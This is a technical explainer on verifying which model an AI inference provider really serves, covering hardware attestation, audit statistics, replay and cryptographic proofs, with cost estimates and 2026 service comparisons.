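Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Suppose the machine measures its firmware, operating system, serving software and weights, in that order. If the provider swaps in a 4-bit copy of the weights, the last h changes, which changes the final m. The provider would have to break the hash function to get the expected m.

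Ordinary measured boot doesn't measure the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the boot process, the operating system and the program files as the measured parts. A design meant to show which model is running must also measure the weights, as Cai and colleagues' proposal does.

The customer's software then sends a random number, n, called a challenge. The enclave has already created a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. In simplified form, the processor signs the measurement together with the challenge and the enclave's public key, pk:

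report = Sign(m, n, Hash(pk))

The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that m has the expected value, that n is the number they just sent, and that pk belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection. The GPU supplies its own signed report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signing key is fused into the GPU during manufacture, and software can't read it.

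A developer can use the same exchange to control where its closed model runs. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE. Under it, the developer encrypts its weights before sending them to someone else's machines, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose report meets the developer's conditions.

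### Connecting the report to a response

The enclave's key pair links the measurement to a particular response. The customer's encrypted connection can end inside the enclave, so that only the measured software can read the prompt and reply to it, or the software can sign each response with the private key. 0G (2026), a company that runs a network of independent providers, says its service signs every response this way.

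Without this link, a provider could produce valid reports on one genuine machine while answering customers from a cheaper one. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a product announcement, explains that a report without the link shows only that a genuine enclave exists somewhere on the network. The product therefore puts the fingerprint of the connection's security certificate in the report. The challenge similarly prevents the provider from sending an old report from before it changed the software.

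An encrypted connection provides evidence only to the customer using it, so a later auditor needs a signed record. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, argues that existing attestation frameworks establish what a machine is running but produce no evidence about individual requests. It proposes a receipt, signed inside the enclave, that ties together hashes of the model, the input and the output. The July version covers one request to one model and leaves chains of several services for later.

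NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down later requests. But some serving software can load new weights without restarting. A provider has to disable that feature or measure the new weights too, or the attestation report will describe a model that is no longer running.

### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues, who favour trusted hardware over software tests, timed Llama-3-8B in vLLM on one H100 with the protected mode on and off. Other groups have measured the slowdown on several kinds of hardware. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that throughput on an H100 fell by 4 to 8 per cent, and that the drop shrank as batches and inputs grew.

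The GPU does its arithmetic at normal speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes between the CPU and the GPU, and from a short, fixed delay each time the CPU gives the GPU more work. Larger batches spread that delay over more tokens. When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange.

Configuration matters more than any of this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on B200 GPUs with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. A server that normally generates 1,000 tokens per second would generate 970 to 990 with well-configured software and 600 to 700 with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and several of the 2024 study's authors worked for Phala Network, which sells attested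 inference. The low figures are plausible because the two groups broadly agree, but a provider shouldn't expect them without some engineering work.

Protection can also slow down switching between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an experiment by Martinez Ibarra and others in which unprotected machines swapped models faster. This would matter most to a provider that offers many rarely used models on a few GPUs.

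### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that the company calls "just a sketch". The design is meant to protect users' data and prevent theft of Anthropic's weights.

Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs on a separate virtual machine. It decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), and encrypts the results before returning them. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip measures the loader's machine as it starts, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is right.

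Anthropic says the design keeps data confidential whatever the rest of the system does, but that guarantee isn't enough for a customer to identify the model. The unprotected software controls which calls are made to the accelerator, so a report on the loader alone wouldn't show that the server had made all the calls the model requires. A customer would need a report that also covered this software, or a loader that enforced the full sequence of calls.

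### Services on offer in 2026

Most companies that offer attested inference sell it as a way to keep prompts private. A customer checks the enclave before sending it a confidential prompt. The provider can keep that prompt secret and still answer it with a compressed model, so a customer who wants to verify which model is running has to find out whether the attested measurement covers the weights.

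*Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that fetches and checks providers' reports every day. In May 2026, it showed the following results:

| Service | Evidence that passed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Challenge, CPU and GPU reports, link to a key, hash of the software configuration | The check on the machine behind the gateway failed |
| RedPill, models on Phala's own software | The same | A development system that lets the operator log in |
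| RedPill, models supplied by Chutes | Challenge, CPU report, link to a key | No GPU report or software hash |
| Venice, one GLM-5 endpoint | The same as NEAR AI | The other three endpoints returned no report |
| Tinfoil | None that the automatic check could retrieve | A separate manual audit was favourable |

None of these columns covers the weights. Tinfoil does tie a commitment to its weights to the enclave's measurement, according to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey. For Venice, a reseller, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) traced the chain of reports from the gateway to the machine behind it and found that the measured claims left out both the serving software and the model weights. A customer could confirm that Venice's route used protected machines, but not which model they ran.

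Phala's *Confidential AI Models* says customers can check each response against an attestation report, a signed receipt and a hash of the response. These could show which machine produced an answer, but they could identify the model only if the machine had also measured its weights.

Larger companies have published less that a customer can check. The AI company Cohere added enclaves to its Model Vault service in September and plans to publish the full serving software for auditors, Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. OpenAI began a closed test of a service called Private Inference in November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works. Google's Private AI Compute is hard for outsiders to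 verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the program files, as *OpenPcc* (2026) points out.

### What the customer has to trust

Every attestation report depends on the chip maker's keys. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip produced it or an attacker produced it with an extracted key. The customer also relies on the chip maker's firmware to measure the software correctly and keep the enclave isolated.

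Physical security matters especially here because the provider being checked often controls the machine. Researchers have published physical attacks on chips of this kind, and vendors don't claim to stop them all. OPAQUE refers users to that research, and according to noze, NVIDIA lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as outside the scope of the H100's protection.

A matching hash is useful only if the customer knows which software it corresponds to. The provider must therefore publish the source code, and someone else must be able to compile it into an identical file. Bednar found that a gateway on Venice's route compiled its code at start-up, so there was no fixed program file to compare.

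Someone also has to vouch for the expected hash, as with the commitment behind a cryptographic proof. The hash changes with every software update, so someone has to keep reviewing new versions. NEAR AI records its software changes on a public blockchain, where outsiders can see when they happened. Google compares its machines' reports with internal reference values, so a customer has to trust Google that those values are right.

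Few people do this reviewing. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind several of these services, done in 2025. Miller also describes flaws that volunteer reviewers missed. The checking tools can be faulty too. The registry's maintainers disclose that one tool they use reads tokens from NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services without checking the signatures, which makes some of the passes in the table weaker evidence than they appear to be.

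### Routers and chips without enclaves

A routing service puts another machine between the customer and the model. If the customer's connection ends at the router, the router's report covers only the router's software. The router must then check the machine that runs the model and refuse to use it if the check fails. On Venice's route, the software recorded the result of this check but didn't block requests when the check failed. NEAR AI's gateway checked the machines behind it but had no list of permitted software, so any Intel enclave with up-to-date security would have passed.

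Customers can close some of these gaps themselves. According to the registry, client software for NEAR AI caught a live substitution on 5 May 2026 by comparing the model's name with the one requested. The customer had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the service had switched to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B without notice. The registry doesn't give a reason for the switch, and redirecting requests for a retired model would produce the same mismatch.

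Anthropic says that some accelerators don't fully support enclaves. Without that support, a report from the CPU can show which software sent work to the accelerator, but the accelerator can't sign a report about its own state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach such an accelerator to the CPU's enclave, but the customer then has to trust more of the system.

Running the whole model on a protected CPU avoids the problem but costs much more. Running a model in the prototype described in *Attestable Audits* (2025) cost 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. In the prototype, an auditor loads a test and a provider loads an encrypted model into the same enclave. The enclave can also attest that a compressed copy came from the original model, which would help an evaluator match test results to a deployment.

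A deployment can be too large for one protected system, even with suitable GPUs. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems support protection across up to eight GPUs, so a deployment that needs more has to run on at least two such systems. The customer would then need a report from each system and evidence that the connection between them was secure.

### Compared with a cryptographic proof

Attestation works with the floating-point software that providers already use, so the customer gets the original model instead of an integer surrogate. It typically reduces throughput by a few per cent, whereas producing a full proof takes at least 41 times as long as running the model. The measurement can also cover the sampler and, if the provider includes it, any hidden system prompt.

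If the measured software both generates the text and signs it, attestation supports the claim that the model generated the text, which activation fingerprints do not settle. But a program that signed finished text from another model would also have a valid measurement, so the hash is weak evidence until someone has read the code.

A proof doesn't depend on the chip maker or on who controls the machine. It also checks the result against fixed rules, while attestation shows only which software was loaded. Anthropic's sampling fault in 2025 would have passed an attestation check, because the approved software itself produced the wrong tokens. Attestation might have caught the routing fault, but only if the measurement included the setting that distinguished the wrong servers from the right ones.

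Attestation can miss security flaws in the same way. Miller describes two breaches at providers of attested inference in November 2026. One provider had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The other's enclave was running software with an exploitable flaw, so its attestation could be accurate while an attacker was running code on the machine.

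## The same audit under each method

Suppose a provider advertises a 16-bit model but answers a share f of requests with a 4-bit copy. Each kind of check could expose this, but the checks differ in what they require, how much overhead they add and how they could miss the copy.

| Method | Weights needed by the verifier | What the provider must do | Claim tested | Cost to the verifier | Cost to the provider | Main blind spot |
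|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | None if there is a trusted endpoint | Nothing | All three at once | Hundreds of requests, plus reference answers | None | A small f |
| Bit-exact recomputation | Yes | Log its hardware, software and batch sizes | Identity and execution, plus generation if it logs the seed | The same type of GPU, or a slow emulator | Record-keeping | Requests missing from the log |
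| Replay with a shared seed | Yes | Accept the seed and disclose its sampler | All three at once | One prefill pass per reply | Almost none | Short replies |
| Activation fingerprint | Usually | Record and send fingerprints | Identity and execution | One prefill pass per reply | About 1 per cent of throughput for TOPLOC | Text written by another model |
| Full proof | None | Serve the integer surrogate and prove replies | All three, for the surrogate | About 20 seconds per proof | 41 to 94 times the GPU time | A commitment to the wrong weights |
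| Proof of a random part | Usually none | Commit to a record of each reply | Mainly identity and execution | Seconds to minutes per proof | Varies widely between prototypes | Small changes to a reply |
| Attestation | None | Use an enclave that measures the weights | Identity, plus generation if the enclave signs replies | Checking signatures and reviewing code | Usually a few per cent of throughput | Faults in the approved software |

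A method that tests all three claims at once responds to the wrong weights, faulty arithmetic or the wrong sampler, but doesn't show which one caused the failure. How much attestation slows a server depends on how busy the server is. In Cai and colleagues' test on an H100, the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 per cent with one.

### How the share changes the effort

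A behavioural audit sees a mixture of both models' answers. Say the claimed model answers yes 50 per cent of the time and the 4-bit copy 70 per cent. If the provider uses the copy for half its requests, the endpoint answers yes 60 per cent of the time. The gap halves, so MMD², which depends on the square of the gap, falls from 0.08 to 0.02. In general,

MMD²(f) = f² · MMD²(1)

Random error in the measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many answers. The number of answers needed therefore grows roughly as 1/f².

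It grows much more slowly for a check that can judge each request almost with certainty, because a single substituted reply is enough. The chance that n randomly chosen requests all miss the copy is (1 − f)ⁿ, so 95 per cent detection takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The table compares this with an ordinary statistical test on the yes-or-no example, at 95 per cent power and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent:

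| Share f | MMD² | Answers needed from each side | Requests needed if each can be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 150 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 640 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 16,000 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.000008 | 1.6 million | 299 |

A gap of 20 percentage points is wider than compression usually causes. Gao and colleagues' MMD test had a median power of 77 per cent with 250 completions when the altered model answered every request. MMD² shrinks with the square of f, the share of requests the altered model answers, so at f = 0.1 the test would need about 25,000 completions for the same power. This also explains why the test failed when Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from an 8-bit model, which reduced MMD² to 4 per cent of its full value.

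An auditor could afford to collect many more samples. Ventor-QTest's 600 one-token requests cost a third of a US cent, so a hundred times as many would cost about 33 cents. But a provider that receives 60,000 requests for random digits could easily recognise the audit. A larger sample also makes a test more sensitive to harmless software differences, which may have a larger effect than the substitution when f is small.

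*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sets its thresholds to allow for the undocumented temperatures, penalties and system prompts that honest providers use. With these thresholds and 200 requests, the rank-based and MMD tests had zero power to detect an endpoint that used another model for 10 per cent of short replies.

### Looking for odd replies

A text test can avoid some of this cost by looking for individual replies that the claimed model would rarely write. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe such a method, IRIS. It asks for random numbers or strings and counts "tells", which are replies that look unusual for the claimed model. Suppose 1 per cent of the claimed model's replies are tells, compared with 41 per cent of the substitute's. If 5 per cent of an endpoint's replies are tells, the estimated share is

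f = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.41 − 0.01) = 0.1

The number of requests then grows roughly as 1/f, as long as tells from the substitute outnumber those from the claimed model. At f = 0.01 in this example, the endpoint's rate would be 1.4 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from 1 per cent, so the number of requests would again grow more like 1/f². When another model answered 30 per cent of requests, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent. Those figures cover only pairs of models whose replies differed enough for the method to work.

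API-TAIL applies a similar idea to ordinary prompts. The verifier runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how surprising the reply's tokens are. It then picks the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes differences that affect every reply. Finally, it counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. With 200 requests and f = 0.1, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent.

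In one of the three weaker results, the test never detected that an earlier release of the claimed model, served by its own developer, was answering a tenth of requests under typical user settings. Doubling the number of requests to 400 made no difference.

Both sets of power tests used other models as the substitutes. A 4-bit copy would probably produce far fewer odd replies, and API-TAIL's list of honest configurations deliberately includes some changes in precision. These methods therefore provide much stronger evidence against a swap to another model than against the 4-bit copy in this case.

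### Why short replies decide little

Replay with a shared seed can detect a 4-bit copy, but a single request is enough only if the reply is long enough. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit copies chose the same token as the reference about 92.5 per cent of the time, while honest copies of the two smaller models did so about 99 per cent of the time. If positions were independent, a 20-token reply from the 4-bit copy would match the reference completely 21 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of honest replies of that length would contain a mismatch.

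The size of each mismatch provides more information, but reliably identifying a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B still took about 1,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues regard a fully matching reply as effectively legitimate, since the claimed model would have written the same text. The customer loses nothing on that reply, but a provider that used the 4-bit copy has still broken its promise about precision.

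A check that catches only some substituted replies needs more requests, because the formula then uses f multiplied by the detection rate. At f = 0.1, a check that catches half of them needs 59 requests instead of 29. At f = 0.01 and a detection rate of 1.3 per cent, the lowest that Guo and colleagues found for 8-bit copies, it would need about 23,000 requests. A 4-bit copy should be easier to catch.

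A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies would also raise about three false flags in 299 requests to an honest provider. Keeping the chance of any false flag across those requests to 1 per cent would require a check that wrongly flags only about one honest reply in 30,000. With a higher false-positive rate, the verifier has to require several flags, which takes more requests.

Activation fingerprints work on much shorter replies, but Karvonen and colleagues measured the fingerprints' performance over all false-positive rates below 1 per cent, not at one in 30,000. With attestation, a customer doesn't need to sample. If the enclave signs every reply, the customer's software can check each one and reject any without a valid signature.

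### The price of 299 full proofs

At f = 0.01, a verifier with a check that never misses a substituted reply needs 299 requests. The rates that Help Net Security reports for FlashProve give the price of proving that many windows of 1,024 tokens:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proving on one H100 | 299 × 1,024 tokens ÷ 110 tokens per second | 46 minutes |
| Data to download | 299 × 18.78 MB | 5.6 GB |
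| Checking on 24 threads | 299 × 17 seconds | 85 minutes |

The total excludes the one-off commitment to the weights, and the 46-minute figure is based on the provider proving requests in batches. At the 58.8 seconds that *Maverick* reports for a single request, 299 separate proofs would take almost five hours. Checking might take much less than 85 minutes. One thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a processor with enough memory to check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, could in principle finish in about five minutes.

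The calculation assumes that the provider committed to its weights, and to each request, reply and seed, before learning which requests the verifier would audit. Otherwise the provider could send those requests to the genuine model, or replace a substitute model's reply with a genuine one before proving it.

The provider must also serve the version of the model that the proof covers, because replies from the original floating-point model would nearly always fail a strict check. FlashProve's test model already has 4-bit weights, so its figures indicate only the resources such an audit might need, not whether it would detect this substitution.

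The share of each reply that the proof covers matters even more. If a default FlashProve proof covered only one token, and that token differed in 8 per cent of substituted replies, the verifier would need about 3,700 proofs, which would take nearly ten hours of GPU time. FlashProve's looser rule for whole replies would avoid the extra proofs, but a 4-bit copy might satisfy it.

Sable, which proves whole replies under a strict rule, fits the assumption better. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 US cents per 4,096-token text, 299 proofs would cost about $19. They would take almost eight hours on one GPU and fill 42 GB.

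It is therefore practical to audit replies occasionally, but not to prove every one. Song's prototype takes about 103 times as long to prove a reply as to generate it, so Song suggests proving at most 1 per cent of replies to keep the extra work below that of running the service. At that rate, a service with 30,000 requests a day would produce enough proofs to detect f = 0.01 within a day, while one with 300 would need about 100 days.

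### A customer of a closed model

A customer of a closed model can't replay its replies, so the options depend on who sells the service.

If the customer buys through a reseller, the developer's endpoint can serve as the reference. A short fingerprint test such as Bruckner's costs little and can run every week. A reseller that forwards requests to the developer should return answers from nearly the same distribution, unless it adds a system prompt or changes the settings. A large difference is therefore more suspicious than one between two independent hosts of an open model. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to differences in quantization and GPU kernels.

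A customer who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference, and saving dated answers can reveal only later changes. A share of 1 per cent would almost certainly go unnoticed in either case.

The customer then has to ask for attestation that covers the weights, or for cryptographic proofs. Ticong advises buyers of proofs to ask which model commitment a trusted party has authenticated, which outputs the proof covers, and what deviations it permits. Few services offer such evidence. A customer with enough bargaining power could instead negotiate a contract that specifies the precision and lets the customer send in an independent auditor.

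Customers can also use proofs to convince someone else. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) gives Anthropic's example of a developer who wants to show that an advanced cybersecurity model reviewed its code. A behavioural audit of the endpoint wouldn't help, because it can't reliably show which model did that one review.

### A customer of an open-weight host

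Replay is the best starting point because the weights are open. Without the host's cooperation, the customer can send ordinary prompts at a temperature of zero and compare the replies with those from a reference deployment. A typical audit with the *token-difr* package collects enough text to detect a host that serves the 4-bit copy most of the time.

To find a smaller share, the customer should ask for long replies and score each one separately instead of averaging across them. At f = 0.1, 29 replies of about 1,000 tokens would probably include a substituted one, and the customer can judge replies of that length fairly well by replaying them. Even at f = 0.01, the customer would have to replay only about 300,000 tokens. A few hundred ordinary requests spread over several weeks would also attract less attention than thousands of identical ones.

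A host could still treat greedy requests differently, so some of the requests should use a normal temperature and a seed the customer chooses. The popular serving engine vLLM accepts a seed as a standard setting, although a host may ignore the seed or use another sampler. If the host doesn't support seeds, the customer can use cross-entropy instead, which takes more tokens.

A customer with many short replies would naturally try activation fingerprints next. These fingerprints require the host to change its software, so a large customer is more likely to get them than a small one. A full proof adds little for a customer who can already run the model.

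### A regulator with access to the provider

A regulator can require records that no customer could obtain. The provider could commit every day to a log of its requests, replies, seeds and software settings. The regulator would then choose random entries and replay them on a machine it controls inside the provider's building, so the weights never leave the building. A sample of 299 long replies is enough for f = 0.01, however large the service is, provided the check reliably detects a substituted reply.

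The sample can't include requests that the provider left out of the log. To look for those, the regulator could collect replies from customers and check that those replies appear in the log. The regulator also needs evidence that the copy on its own machine is the model the provider advertises, such as a commitment recorded when an independent evaluator tested the model.

Attestation would complement the replay because it can cover every reply from every machine with modest overhead. Replay could detect faults in approved software, which attestation would not. If the provider also recorded batch sizes, the regulator could repeat some requests bit for bit and look for smaller deviations.

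Proofs become worthwhile when the regulator can't see the weights, as might happen with a foreign provider. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models, without inspecting its weights or hardware. Proofs of sampled replies would support that claim only if the log were complete, because another model could answer requests that never reached the log.

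### When to move to a stronger check

A cheap behavioural audit is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but how much weight a single flag deserves depends on the audit's false-positive rate. The highest rate on an honest endpoint was 6.9 per cent, at which a weekly API-TAIL audit would raise three or four false flags a year. If the verifier repeated each flagged audit with new prompts and acted only on a second flag, it would act on a false positive about once every four years, assuming the two results were independent.

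Requiring two audits to flag the model also makes it easier to miss a real substitution. A test with a power of 0.69 would flag a substitution twice in a row only 48 per cent of the time. A larger second audit reduces this problem. In one setting, API-TAIL's power rose from 0.69 with 200 requests to 0.93 with 400, so both audits would flag the substitution about 64 per cent of the time.

Repeating the audit doesn't help with a mistake that affects every run, such as an outdated chat template in the reference. After a second flag, the verifier should check the template, settings and advertised precision, and then switch to a different kind of evidence. If the host serves an open-weight model, the verifier should replay the replies that raised the flag. A customer of a closed model can ask the provider for an attestation or proof of those replies or, if it can't supply either, an explanation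 of the difference.

The verifier should also run the stronger check on a few random requests when the behavioural audit passes. A provider that uses the 4-bit copy for 1 per cent of requests would rarely fail the audit, so a verifier who waited for a failure might never run the check that could catch the provider.

### When two checks disagree

Two checks can disagree because they covered different requests. If the verifier audits the text of some replies on Monday and replays a different set on Thursday, the provider may have fixed a fault in between, or the second sample may have missed the replies that came from a substituted model. The verifier should first run both checks on the same saved replies.

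If the behavioural audit still fails but the stronger check passes, the stronger check may have tested a narrower claim. An activation fingerprint can be correct even when a 4-bit copy wrote the text. Software with a sampling fault can pass attestation, and a proof can cover only one token or use a commitment to 4-bit weights. If the stronger check covered the right weights and the whole reply, the error is more likely in the behavioural audit's reference.

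A small f or light quantization could produce the opposite result, where the text passes but the stronger check fails. If the text test has low power, passing it is little reason to dismiss the failure. But the stronger check could also fail because of a different GPU, a new version of the sampler, or a comparison between an honest floating-point model and an integer surrogate. The verifier can test this by running the claimed model on trusted hardware with the provider's software and settings. If that deployment fails too, the check needs new thresholds or a better reference. If it passes and the provider keeps failing, the verifier has good evidence that the provider isn't running what it advertised, and can send the provider the saved replies and ask for the server records.
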